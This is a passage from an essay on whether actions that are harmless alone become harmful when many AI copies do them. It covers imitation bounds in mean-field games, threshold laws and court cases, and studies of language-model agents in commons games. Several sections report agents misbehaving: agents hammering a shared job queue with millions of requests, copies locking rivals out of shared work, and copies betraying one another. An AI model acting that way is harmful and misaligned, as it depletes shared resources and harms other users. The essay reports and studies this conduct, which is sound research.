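With a horizon of 10, L_P and L_E both 0.25, and L_r and r_max both 1, the first bound is 100δ. In the second, 1.5¹⁰ is about 57.7, and dividing by 0.5² gives about 230.7. Multiplying by 2 and by 2.25 gives about 1,038, and adding 100 gives a bound of about 1,138δ. If the horizon doubles to 20, the first bound rises to 400δ and the second to about 60,000δ.

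The proofs show that the difference comes from how the crowd behaves. A lone imitator's mistakes gradually make its likely position differ from an expert's, but the crowd around it still behaves as it did in the recordings, so the gap grows by at most δ per step. In a population of imitators, the crowd drifts away from the experts' crowd. This changes what the imitators' actions lead to (L_P) and which actions they choose (L_E), so in this example the gap can grow at each step by half its own size in addition to δ. After nine steps, the lone imitator's gap is at most 9δ, while the gap between the two populations can reach about 75δ.

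These bounds describe the worst case and are not measured losses. In the game with the good and bad states, an imitator that is careless 1% of the time has a δ of 0.02. When it is alone among experts for ten steps, the first bound limits its loss to 2 points, and its average loss is 0.44. For a population of these imitators, the second bound is about 43 points, which guarantees nothing here because no agent can lose more than 9. The population still does badly, with an average loss of 3.6 points.

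Ramponi and colleagues avoid the exponential bound by measuring error differently. They compare what the two populations end up doing, including how many agents reach each state, rather than their choices in the experts' situations. Exploitability then grows at most with the square of the horizon. Lambrecht and Laurière prove a similar bound for crowds with common noise. With the numbers in the worked example, their bound is 187.5 times the new error.

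However, the new error can be much larger than δ. In the game with the good and bad states, it almost reaches its maximum of 2 by the last of the ten steps. Measuring the new error also requires running the imitators as a population, whereas recordings of experts are enough to estimate δ.

### Policies that see the crowd

Lambrecht and Laurière also tested how much it helps an imitator to see the crowd. They trained two kinds of policy on the same experts. One received only the agent's own position and the time, and the other also received the distribution of the population. The experiments used three games:

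- In the first, agents choose between two alternatives that get worse as they fill up, and random shocks sometimes override their choices. The training data contained 2,000 recordings of 100 agents each.
- The second is the beach bar, with 50 steps.
- The third has 30 steps and two night clubs on a loop of 20 positions. Here agents want company, but the music stops at a club when more than 10% of the population is there, and they then head for the other club.

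The researchers tried 25 combinations of two parameters in each game, such as how often shocks occur and how much agents dislike crowds. They ran the procedure five times for each combination, for a total of 375 runs across all the games. They used *fictitious play* to produce the experts for the beach and night-club games. This method repeatedly trains a new policy to do as well as possible against the average crowd produced by all the earlier policies. They then trained a single policy to reproduce that average crowd.

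They report that the policy that saw the crowd consistently did better in all three games, although its advantage in matching the experts' reward was less clear in the night clubs. The results varied considerably with the parameters. The other policy failed because it learned only the experts' average behaviour. Suppose the bar is overcrowded half the time, and experts leave when it is and stay when it isn't. A policy that cannot see the crowd will learn to leave half the time, whether or not the bar is overcrowded, so it will often leave when there is room or stay when there isn't.

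This is good evidence that imitators should see the crowd when experts respond to it. But the shocks kept changing the crowd's distribution during training, so the recordings included the experts' responses to many different distributions. Without the shocks, the crowd would have changed the same way every time, and the extra input would have been as uninformative as a count that is always 1.

The experiments also don't test how accurate Theorem 3.1 is, because the theorem assumes that rewards change smoothly with the distribution. At the beach bar and the night clubs, rewards jump when the crowd passes 10%, so no finite value of L_r describes them. Many other threshold problems would also break this assumption. Theorem 3.5 doesn't need the assumption, because the crowd around a lone imitator doesn't change.

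### Policies that take the number of agents as an input

A policy can receive the shares of a population in different places without receiving the total number of agents. In *Population-size-Aware Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Games*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained policies that receive the population size, N, rather than the number of agents performing a particular act. One of their examples is a city's taxis, which may number a handful at midnight and several hundred in the rush hour. A driver's best way of finding passengers depends on how many other drivers are looking.

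Li and colleagues first used a taxi game with between 2 and 50 agents. A policy trained only with 20 agents did badly in games of other sizes. Training one policy on a mixture of sizes, without giving it the number of agents, improved the results but left it far from equilibrium. Their method gives the policy this number and uses a second neural network to adjust the policy's parameters to it. When they trained it on games of 2 to 200 agents, in the taxi game and two others, it came much closer to equilibrium than the alternatives.

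Li and colleagues gave the policy the number of agents in binary. Entering the number directly could make training collapse, probably because large numbers dominated the updates. They also found that policies for different numbers of agents became more alike as those numbers grew. For example, the policies for 185 and 200 agents represented the same situations in similar ways.

A policy trained with up to 200 agents may not work with 1,000. When Li and colleagues tried the policies on games outside the training set, performance fluctuated and was sometimes much worse, even for the policies that received the number of agents. This can happen, for example, if a policy receives that number in binary. Writing 1,000 in binary takes ten digits, and the first two, which stand for 512 and 256, are 0 for every number up to 200. Training on games of 2 to 200 agents therefore can't determine how the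 policy will respond when either of those digits is 1.

Li and colleagues' policies also learned by trial and error. The program played games of many sizes and received a reward each time, so it had direct evidence of what worked at each size. A learner that only watches one or two people receives no rewards and doesn't see games of other sizes.

### Shares, numbers and permissions

The mean-field results apply only partly to the question of how many agents may perform an act. The theory assumes an infinite population and varies how it is distributed. Ten users among 100 agents and 1,000 users among 10,000 are both a share of 10%, so they are equivalent in a mean-field game. Li and colleagues used games with a finite number of agents, but the rewards in those games also depend on shares. Using shares suits a beach that grows with the number of visitors, but a lake of fixed size can be safe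 with ten users and ruined by 1,000.

The recordings also differ from those in the work on imitation, where the experts make up the entire population. Replacing all of those experts with perfect imitators changes nothing, and both bounds are zero when δ is zero. But an operator who makes a thousand perfect copies of one vacationer creates a crowd that no recording showed. The bounds describe how copying errors can grow in a crowd, which on the lake is a danger in addition to the missing rule.

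Equilibrium is also a poor guide to permissibility, because exploitability measures how much one agent could gain by changing its behaviour alone, not how badly everyone is doing. The population of slightly careless imitators lost an average of 3.6 points per agent in ten steps. A perfectly careful agent among them would probably have fallen too and lost only about 0.19 points less than the others, so the policy's exploitability is about 0.19 by the standard definition. Ramponi and colleagues treat the population's whole loss as its exploitability, which would be correct only if a careful agent could stay safe while everyone around it fell. Their simulation therefore shows how much harm imitation errors can do to a population, rather than how far the population is from equilibrium.

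Ramponi and colleagues distinguish an equilibrium from a *social optimum*, the policy that gives agents the highest average reward when all of them follow it. An operator who controls every copy could aim for the social optimum. But this requires knowing the rewards, including how much they would fall in a collapse that nobody has recorded. The social optimum may also differ from people's moral judgments, since someone who universalizes could object to a single user even when that user increases the total reward.

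With the invented figures for the lake, an equilibrium can be the worst outcome. When all 20 vacationers use the hook, exploitability is zero, because the fish are gone whether or not any one of them stops. Exploitability is 1 if nobody uses the hook, since one vacationer could then gain a point by using it.

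## Does written text supply what demonstrations leave out?

The learners discussed so far learned from recordings of behaviour, from comparisons between options, or from games they played themselves. Language models learn mostly from text, and people write about things that nobody has yet done. Before anyone has bought the new hook, a biologist could publish an estimate of how many of its users the lake can support. This is the strongest reply to the argument about demonstrations, because text could give a learner evidence about numbers of actors that have never occurred.

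Experiments by Levine and colleagues support the reply. None of their participants had fished on the lake, but those who took numbers into account mostly changed their answers around the limit they had read about. If a person can learn the limit from a paragraph, a language model might too, since it has been trained on far more text about fisheries, traffic, spam and shared pastures than any person has read.

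Written text can supply what demonstrations leave out. The proof assumed that the data depend on the rule only through its value at the observed count, but what people write can also depend on its value at other counts. Suppose 90% of lakes with a limit of seven have a sign on the jetty stating it, and 1% of lakes with no limit have the same sign by mistake. Seeing one sign then multiplies the odds of the limit by 90. A learner that began with odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of the simpler rule, no limit, would still favour it by about 11 to 1. A second, independent source of the same quality would bring the odds to about 8 to 1 in favour of the limit, which no number of recordings of a lone user could do.

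How much a text helps depends on what it states. A news report that 1,000 users emptied a lake gives the value of the rule g at one new count. A sign gives a threshold, which determines g at every count as long as extra users never make a wrong act permissible. A description of how fast the fish breed and how many each hook catches gives the harm function U(n), from which a reader can work out limits for lakes without signs.

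### Numbers in the law on email

Some laws set exact thresholds. *Fraud and related activity in connection with electronic mail* (2011), a section of the U.S. Code that originated in the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, makes it a crime to send "multiple" commercial messages in a deceptive or unauthorized way, such as by forging the sender's details or breaking into someone else's computer to send them. "Multiple" means more than 100 messages in 24 hours, more than 1,000 in 30 days, or more than 10,000 in a year. Someone who forges 50 messages a day stays under the daily limit but exceeds the 30-day limit on day 21. Sending more than 2,500, 25,000 or 250,000 messages in the same periods can raise the maximum prison sentence from one year to three.

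Nobody could learn these numbers from a recording of a single message. But they limit the rate per actor, r, not the number of actors, n. If 10,000 unconnected people each forge 100 messages on one day and then stop, recipients get a million deceptive messages even though none of the senders has sent "multiple" messages.

The result is probably different if one operator is behind all of them. Under definitions elsewhere in the U.S. Code, anyone who pays or induces another person to send a message has also initiated it. A court might well treat an operator's copies the same way, and the operator would then be responsible for all million messages. The offence also covers people who register five or more accounts under a false identity and send multiple messages from any combination of them, so splitting the messages between those accounts does not avoid the offence. The law therefore adds up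 messages across senders when one person controls them, but a copy that checked only its own outbox would find 100 messages and conclude that it was within the limit.

The offence does not limit honest advertising, however large the volume. But in findings reproduced in the U.S. Code, Congress explained that volume matters because wanted messages can get lost among unwanted ones and mail providers can handle only a limited volume without investing in more equipment. These findings concern the total from all senders, so a learner can infer more about U from them than from the thresholds. The remedy that follows is narrower, giving recipients a right to decline further mail from the same source. That works well against one account that sends 10,000 advertisements, but does nothing about 10,000 accounts that send one each, because each account has already sent its only message by the time anyone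 objects.

Mail providers also set volume thresholds. Since 2024, Google has required anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts to authenticate them and, for marketing messages, to offer one-click unsubscribing. Google counts messages by domain, so this threshold too applies to one sender's volume. Senders who pass it take on extra duties but are not banned.

Some written rules limit the number of people who may act. A lift has a sign stating its maximum number of passengers, and many fisheries issue a fixed number of licences. Such rules give a learner the information that the lake recordings lack, but they mostly exist where somebody already controls who gets in.

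### Courts that imagine many people doing the same thing

Other legal texts provide a method instead of a number. US copyright law permits some copying without the owner's consent as *fair use*. Judges weigh four factors, including the effect on the market for the original. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music, Inc.* (1994) concerned a parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" by the rap group 2 Live Crew. Quoting a copyright treatise, the Court held that judges must consider both the harm done by the particular copier and whether "unrestricted and widespread conduct of the sort engaged in by the defendant" would substantially damage the potential market.

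The Court's test is close to universalization, since it counts the harm that many copiers would do against even the first. But the test assumes that the conduct is widespread, whereas the model of Levine and colleagues uses the number of people who would act if they felt free to. Read literally, the Court's test is no more lenient toward a copier when few others would want to do the same.

The result also depends on what "sort" of conduct the defendant engaged in. If it is parody, large numbers may matter little, because the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that sales lost to ridicule are not a harm under copyright law. Only sales lost to a substitute are, and a pure parody is rarely a substitute. If it is making rap versions, large numbers matter more, since the song's owner could license such versions and unlicensed ones could take their place. Neither side had presented evidence about that market,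 so the Court sent the case back. As with the customer who dropped his spoon, someone has to decide how to describe the act before counting the people who do it.

The test in effect requires a learner to evaluate U at a large n, but it doesn't supply U. The justices couldn't finish the calculation either without evidence about the market. Verdicts under the test contain some information about large n, because a judge who rules against one copier may have done so partly by imagining thousands of copiers. The learner would have to separate that reasoning from the judge's reasoning about the other three factors.

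The U.S. Supreme Court's *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942) is about adding up small contributions. Filburn, an Ohio farmer, had permission to grow 11.1 acres of wheat and sowed 23. The government penalized him 49 cents a bushel on the extra 239 bushels, or $117.11. He argued that Congress had no power over wheat that a farmer used on his own farm. The Court accepted that his own effect on the demand for wheat might be trivial, but found that the combined effect of many farmers like him was far from trivial, because a farmer who grows his own wheat doesn't buy any. The amount of wheat used on the farms that grew it varied by more than 20% of average production, enough to move the price.

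The ruling settles what Congress may regulate and doesn't imply that Filburn did anything immoral. Wheat is also closer to an aggregation problem than to a threshold problem, since every extra bushel presumably lowers the price a little. The law behind the case is more useful to a learner, because it shows how a limit on a total becomes a limit for individuals. Each year officials divided a national acreage among the states, then the counties, then the farms. If the total supply was going to exceed a normal year's consumption and exports by more than 35%, a compulsory marketing quota also took effect, unless more than a third of the farmers voting on it opposed it.

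Filburn's 11.1 acres therefore depended on the national total and on how many farms shared it. Someone who read only the figure for his farm would not know what it should be if the number of farms doubled. The law also exempted any farm with no more than 15 acres of wheat, so a thousand such farms could together sow 15,000 acres without a quota.

### Explanations of how the harm arises

Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay *The Tragedy of the Commons* offers an explanation instead of a rule. Hardin imagines a pasture open to everyone. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it, but all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing. Each therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin also states the idea of scale-dependent permission directly, writing that the morality of an act depends on the state of the system at the time. In his example, a plainsman 150 years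 earlier could kill a bison, eat only the tongue and leave the rest without being wasteful in any important sense. By 1968 only a few thousand bison were left, and the same act would have been appalling.

An explanation is more useful than a number because it applies to cases its author never considered. A model that had learned from Hardin's essay could infer that each user of the new hook gets the extra fish while everybody shares the loss, so its use will tend to grow beyond what the stock can bear. The model would still have to find out how many users the stock can bear.

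Written explanations can also leave out something important. Hardin's herdsmen, for example, have no rules for sharing their pasture. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that had kept shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems in good condition for centuries by making and enforcing their own rules. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 regulation barred villagers from sending more cows to the common summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Whether a given number of herdsmen ruins a pasture therefore depends on the rules they follow, so U is not a function of n alone. A learner that had read Hardin but not Ostrom would expect ruin at numbers of herdsmen that some villages managed well.

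Like the laws on email and wheat, Törbel's rule set a limit for each person, but it also limited the total, because the valley could produce only so much hay. A limit per person no longer limits the total when the resource it depends on stops being scarce, as happens with written text when a program can produce it.

| Text | What it gives a learner | What the learner still needs |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Code on deceptive email | A threshold for one sender's volume | A limit on the number of senders |
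| U.S. Supreme Court on fair use | A reason to judge one act by the harm that many would do | The harm function |
| U.S. Supreme Court on wheat | A way to divide a limit on the total among individuals | The number of individuals now sharing it |
| Hardin on pastures | The general shape of the harm function | The count at which the harm begins |
| Ostrom on pastures | The effect of the users' own rules on the harm | The rules that the copies will follow |

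### Rules that follow the volume

AI tools have already led some institutions to write new rules about volume. NIH (2025), the US agency that funds medical research, announced that it would accept no more than six applications a year from any one principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. It had evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. Under the same notice, NIH also rejects any application that AI has substantially developed, regardless of how many the investigator submits.

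The limit of six stops an investigator from submitting 40 applications, but it doesn't limit how many investigators can apply. Suppose 10,000 investigators each submit two applications a year, for a total of 20,000. If AI makes applications so easy to write that everybody submits six, reviewers receive 60,000 and nobody has broken the rule. NIH noted that few investigators averaged more than six a year, but that record comes mostly from a time when people had to write applications themselves. Reviewers could presumably cope partly because most investigators stayed well below six.

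The second case is curl, a widely used free program for transferring data. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, curl's founder, Stenberg (2026), explains why the project stopped paying people to report security flaws. Since April 2019 the scheme had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In earlier years more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability, but from 2025 fewer than 5% did. The team therefore had to read more than 20 reports to find one, up from about six or seven. Stenberg attributes much of the change to worthless reports written with AI.

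Stenberg removed the reward, without setting any cap, hoping that fewer people would want to submit invented flaws. The equivalent on the lake would be to reduce the number of interested parties. He decided against charging a fee for each report, partly because a fee would also deter some people who had found real flaws.

Scale is only part of the problem in the curl case. An invented report wastes the team's time even if it is the only one, and Stenberg also complains of worse work by humans and of reporters who care more about winning an argument than about improving the program. Other open-source projects that pay bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had no meaningful increase in reports over the same year, and he doesn't know why curl suffered more. A learner that read about curl would therefore have little idea how many reports to expect at Ruby, or when to stop sending them.

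In both cases the rule came after the volume had grown. Stenberg dates the start of the decline to the second half of 2024, and the bounty ended on 31 January 2026. The volume of unsolicited mail was also already rising when Congress passed the email law. A model that finished training at the start of 2024 could not have read about the NIH limit or the end of curl's bounty, although its users might have been sending the applications and reports that led to them. Written rules mostly concern acts that have already caused trouble. Thousands of copies of a model could do many things that have so far caused none because few people bothered to do them.

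Explanations stay useful longer than rules. A careful reader of the 2003 findings on email could have foreseen both cases, because grant reviewers and programmers also have limited capacity, and good submissions get lost among bad ones. But that reader could not have learned from the findings whether the right limit on applications was six or sixty, or that the next flood would hit grant applications and bug reports rather than job applications or planning objections.

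### Do collections of norms record how many people act?

Researchers have also gathered everyday norms into datasets for training and testing language models. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collected about 292,000 rules of thumb, such as that it is rude to run a blender at 5 a.m. Crowd workers wrote the rules and labelled them for features including whether the action is legal, how much cultural pressure surrounds it, and what share of people would probably agree with the rule. None of the labels gives the number of people who perform the action. The share who agree measures how many people hold the norm. The norm model of Levine and colleagues uses that information, but it does not help someone who universalizes or judges by outcomes.

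*NormBank* (2023), by Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, describes situations in more detail. Each of its roughly 155,000 norms combines a behaviour and a setting with conditions such as a person's role, age or country, and is labelled by whether people would expect the behaviour there. It has no dedicated field for how many others are doing the same thing. An annotator could add the condition that a restaurant is crowded, but that describes how many people are present, which is closer to the population size N than to the actor count n. Even if there were a field for n, annotators who imagine one customer in one restaurant would probably leave it at 1.

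### Documents that developers write for their models

AI developers also write text to tell their models how to behave. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* is written mainly for the Claude models, and the company uses it in training. A document like this could avoid the problem of timing, because the developer knows that many copies will run at once and can write rules for that situation before anything goes wrong.

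The constitution describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices", because many people with different aims send similar messages. It suggests imagining that 1,000 users have sent the same message. If one of them could do enough damage with the answer, Claude should refuse, even if the other 999 are only curious.

This exercise varies who is asking but not how many copies of Claude are acting. Suppose 1,000 honest anglers each ask a copy of Claude to take the new hook out on the lake for them. Each request adds only one user. Someone checking for dangerous people would find none and approve every request, and the fish would die. The exercise would reveal this problem if, after imagining the 1,000 users, Claude also added up the effects of saying yes to all of them in the same place.

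The constitution comes closer to addressing the number of actors when it discusses errors. It warns that Claude's mistakes can be duplicated across conversations, and that copies with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) make highly correlated choices, so consistent mistakes compound. Duplicated errors are an aggregation problem, since bad medical advice harms even the first patient who follows it. Correlation matters just as much in a threshold problem, but no single conversation needs to contain a mistake.

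OpenAI publishes a similar document for its models, the Model Spec. Its 2025 editions commit the company to preventing the use of its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation and exclusion. That wording covers a campaign against one person or millions, so it treats scale as making a wrong act worse. It doesn't address acts that become wrong only at scale.

Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, partly because rules often fail to anticipate new situations. It wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out any rule Anthropic might have written. On the lake, Claude would have to work out the limit from what it had read about fish and hooks. It would also have to know how many other copies were fishing that morning, which no document written before training can contain.

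## Do language models use what they have read about scale?

Reading about a limit protects the lake only if the model uses what it read while it is fishing. This takes three separate abilities. The model can *state* the problem if, when asked, it says that the hook would ruin the lake if everybody used it. It can *notice* the problem if it brings this up during a task that doesn't mention it, such as a customer's request for a boat and the best tackle. It can *act* on the problem by leaving the hook behind or finding out how many others are using it. The reply from text works only if models have all three abilities, because nobody will be asking a thousand working copies about overfishing.

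John's story would be a simple test of stating. A researcher could put it to a model six times, as Levine and colleagues did with people, changing only the number of other vacationers who want the hook. No published study seems to have done this with John's story or a similar one. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compares the moral judgments of single models with those of pairs and groups of three, but it varies the number of judges rather than the number of people performing the act. Most of the evidence comes from games in which several copies of a model share something.

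### Five copies on a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely reused game of this kind, the Governance of the Commons Simulation (GovSim). Five copies of a language model fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month every copy privately chooses its catch, the program announces all the catches, and the copies discuss them. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good. If the lake starts full, each copy can take 10 tons a month indefinitely, because the 50 tons they leave grow back to 100.

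Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to sheep on a pasture and factories on a river. Piatti and colleagues ran each version five times with each of fifteen models. The resource lasted all 12 months in 53.3% of runs with GPT-4o, 46.7% with Claude 3 Opus, 40% with GPT-4 Turbo, 20% with Qwen-110B and 6.7% with GPT-4. It never lasted that long with the other eight models in the main results. Copies of Llama-3-70B used up the whole resource in the first month of every run. These models are now far behind the best ones, so these results are mostly of historical interest.

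The researchers then tested universalization by adding a sentence to each copy's memory, telling it that the resource would shrink by the next month if everyone took more than a stated amount, the current sustainable limit. On average the resource lasted 4 months longer, each copy's total gain rose by 29 units and efficiency rose by 24%. The last two figures express the same improvement, since 29 is 24% of the 120 units a copy gets by taking 10 a month for 12 months.

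The added sentence gave the copies most of the moral reasoning they needed. It contained the question of what would happen if everyone took too much, the answer, and the number at which "too much" began. A copy that received it only had to stay below that number. The test therefore shows that models can use a limit that someone supplies, but not that they can recall one or work it out. It also doesn't separate the effect of the number from the effect of imagining that everyone does the same. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which reuses GovSim to study coordination, leaves the sentence out because it would give the agents reasoning they are supposed to produce themselves.

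Even without that sentence, GovSim's instructions include how quickly the fish regrow, so a copy could calculate the limit without having read anything about fisheries. On a real lake, it would first have to realize that the regrowth rate mattered, then remember it or look it up.

Piatti and colleagues also gave the models short problems to solve outside the game. When a model had to choose a catch without discussion, it chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. The models that did better on this test also kept the resource alive longer in the game, and the scores accounted for 92% of the variation in average survival time between models. In the game, the better models relied on discussion to agree on limits, and overuse rose by 22% when the researchers removed it. A thousand copies working for different customers would normally have no monthly meeting to agree on a limit.

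### Correct answers and unchanged behaviour

Newer models allow a clearer comparison between what a model states and how it acts. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They chose models that companies might run in large numbers, rather than the most capable ones.

Six copies of a model each start with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, a copy puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool holds at least 120 units at the end, each copy keeps what it has left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys all remaining savings with probability p. If every copy contributes 2 units per round, the group reaches the target and each copy keeps 20 units. If no copy contributes, each keeps 40 units with probability 1 − p, which averages 36 units when p is 0.1 and 4 when p is 0.9. The copies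 therefore end up with more on average by reaching the target only when p is above one half.

During the game, the researchers asked some of the copies whether contributing 2 every round or contributing nothing would earn more on average. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly, and their answers changed as the risk rose, but their contributions barely changed. Each model contributed about 20 units per copy both at a risk of 10% and at a risk of 90%.

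This mismatch alone doesn't prove that the models failed to use what they knew. A very cautious player could know that contributing nothing pays more on average and still prefer a certain 20 units. But caution can't explain why four of the five models, all except GPT-5.6 Luna, still contributed when p was zero and there was no catastrophe to prevent.

This behaviour depended on the prompt. With neutral wording, Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed an average of 18.0 units at zero risk and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed 19.9. When Huynh and colleagues added that only the player's own final payoff mattered, the averages fell to 0.3 and 1.4. Both models could therefore infer that contributing was pointless and act accordingly, but they did so only when the prompt told them what to aim for. Otherwise they contributed an equal share, which is considerate and would protect some lakes, but they didn't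 adjust for the risk, which should have changed the decision. The study always used six players, so it doesn't show whether the models would also fail to adjust for the number of players.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), a successor to GovSim, five agents manage a fishery, write rules for it as short computer programs, and vote on them. The agents knew enough to write laws that would have saved the group, but they voted those laws down. Some of the laws removed members from the group, so the votes may partly reflect reluctance to sacrifice someone. Giving the models more room to reason helped somewhat.

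*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found a similar gap in ordinary moral dilemmas. Of the 13 models it examined, some justified their choices with sophisticated moral principles, but those choices fit much cruder ones.

### When better reasoning favours free-riding

Evidence from public-goods games suggests that reasoning for longer before answering may not close the gap. In these games, players can pay into a fund that benefits everyone, but each does better by letting the others pay. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) tested seven families of models in a version where players could also pay to reward or punish each other. Traditional language models cooperated consistently, while cooperation among models built for extended reasoning declined over time or was erratic. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reviews this and related work and concludes that stronger reasoning doesn't reliably produce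 cooperation.

A player that calculates carefully in a public-goods game will find that it always does better by withholding its own contribution. On the lake, a copy that calculates the effect of its own cast will usually find that one more user makes no difference. Both calculations are correct, but the result is bad when everyone acts on them. More reasoning helps only if it includes what happens when all the copies reason the same way, and a model can be very good at calculation and still leave that out.

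Prompts can direct models towards the longer-term question. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes work by Nguyen and colleagues, who had agents in repeated resource games explicitly consider future consequences. These agents managed the resource more sustainably than short-sighted ones. But the researchers had already identified what the agents needed to think about, as with the added sentence in GovSim.

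### Noticing the problem during a task

The most relevant evidence on whether models notice when scale matters comes from agents doing an ordinary task. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed queues of jobs on a computer system with limited capacity. A program that occasionally checks the queue for room does no harm, but the agents had no way to coordinate and wrote programs that checked 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests.

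At that rate, one program makes 108,000 requests an hour, so the problem was the rate of requests as well as the number of programs. Any language model has presumably read about systems that crash because too many programs contact them at once, and many programmers know to make their programs wait longer after each failed attempt. The agents evidently didn't apply this. Anthropic doesn't report whether they could have explained the danger if asked, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they lacked the knowledge or failed to use it.

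The same post gives evidence that copies of a model tend to act alike. When 30 agents based on one model started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could communicate all settled on the same strategy and then betrayed each other at the same time. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all run on the same model.

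It concludes that every model it tested understood in the abstract that sources of information have their own incentives and that agreement isn't necessarily evidence, but that the models weren't disposed to act on this without prompting. This is much like the distinction between stating and acting, but it concerns whom to trust rather than how many may act, so it supports the point about scale only by analogy.

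Newer models may be better at taking other agents into account. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of a model each received orders to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none initially knew about the others. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one copy locking out its rivals or never reached a settlement. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce. But those copies had a strong hint that they weren't alone, because somebody kept undoing their work. A copy on the lake would get no such hint while the number of users was still below the limit.

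### Larger groups

Most successors to GovSim have also used small groups. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) used five copies per run, and *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used three or five. Calling a language model for every decision gets expensive with hundreds of agents.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, avoided this cost by having models write their strategies in advance. Each model described a strategy in plain language and turned it into a program, which then played the game without the model. Some prompts asked for a strategy that favoured the group, and others for one that favoured the individual. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 programs in all, which played in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256.

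One of the three games involves a shared stock, such as a forest. The stock grows back completely if everyone takes a restrained amount, but it is gone after one round if everyone takes twice as much. Gemini's programs did well in groups of four, whatever the mixture of group-minded and selfish strategies. In groups of 64, even its group-minded programs scored only 50% on a scale from the worst possible total to the best. Group-minded programs by Claude and GPT did well at every size. A developer who tested only groups of four would have missed the weakness in Gemini's programs.

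Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who could copy the model and attitude of another user who had earned more. The table gives total welfare after 2,000 rounds of imitation, on the same scale.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying into a public fund | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared stock | 91% | 15% |

Selfish strategies took over in the larger groups in all three games. In small groups, chance sometimes put four cooperative users together. They did well, and others copied them. This is much less likely with 64 users. The declines in the table therefore result largely from what people choose to copy, and are weak evidence of what the models know.

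The harvesting game, like the mean-field games, depends on the share of users who take too much rather than their number, because its stock grows in proportion to the group's size. On a lake of fixed size, a program would have to take less as the group grew. None of these results shows whether a model would write such a program.

### Agents that don't know they are in a group

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of group size most directly. It used the naming game, a standard way to study how conventions form. A program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses one of two words. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. Otherwise, both lose 50. Each agent has a record of its last five encounters. The prompt deliberately does not mention the wider population, so the agents have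 no information that they are in a group.

The researchers used four models (GPT-4o, Phi-4, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1) and eleven pairs of words, many of them related to social groups. Each group of agents consisted of copies of one model. The groups ranged from two agents to a million, according to Quadir, who described the study for City St George's, University of London.

Larger groups were more predictable, but not in proportion to their size. A single GPT-4o agent had no preference between "White" and "African". Groups of three that reached agreement settled on "African" 59.9% of the time, groups of ten 72.0%, groups of 100 98.1%, and groups of 1,000 practically always. The size at which the result became certain varied from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

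In one case, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Someone who had tested Llama alone, or in groups of up to five, would have predicted the wrong word for larger groups.

These changes occur because an agent's choice depends on its record of earlier encounters. In a small group, a word that becomes more common by chance soon fills most of the records, and the group settles on it. In a large group, chance differences average out, and the outcome depends on how the model responds to mixed records. A new agent's first choice doesn't show how it would respond to a mixed record, because its own record is empty.

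Flint and colleagues could still predict the group's behaviour without running a million language models. An agent's record can take 1,365 forms, and for each one they measured how likely a model was to choose each word. They then used these probabilities to simulate groups of any size. Their prediction used the complete set of measurements and a simulation of the right size, whereas a test of one new agent measures only the empty record.

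That result is encouraging for an operator who wants to know how a thousand copies will behave, but it doesn't supply the missing rule for the lake. Measuring the agents is enough to predict the outcome of the naming game because it depends only on them, whereas the outcome on the lake also depends on the fish. An operator could simulate the copies perfectly, predict that 400 of them would use the hook, and still not know how many the fish stock could support.

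The naming game is also a coordination problem with no equivalent of wrongdoing, since either word works equally well as long as everyone uses the same one. Flint and colleagues describe the bias they measured as a mismatch between what single agents prefer and what the group settles on, not a conflict with human values. The agents had no information about the group's size, so they could not have used anything they had read about scale. The study shows why a developer should test several group sizes, but not whether models understand that a permission can stop applying when too many people act on it.

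### How reliable would the copies have to be?

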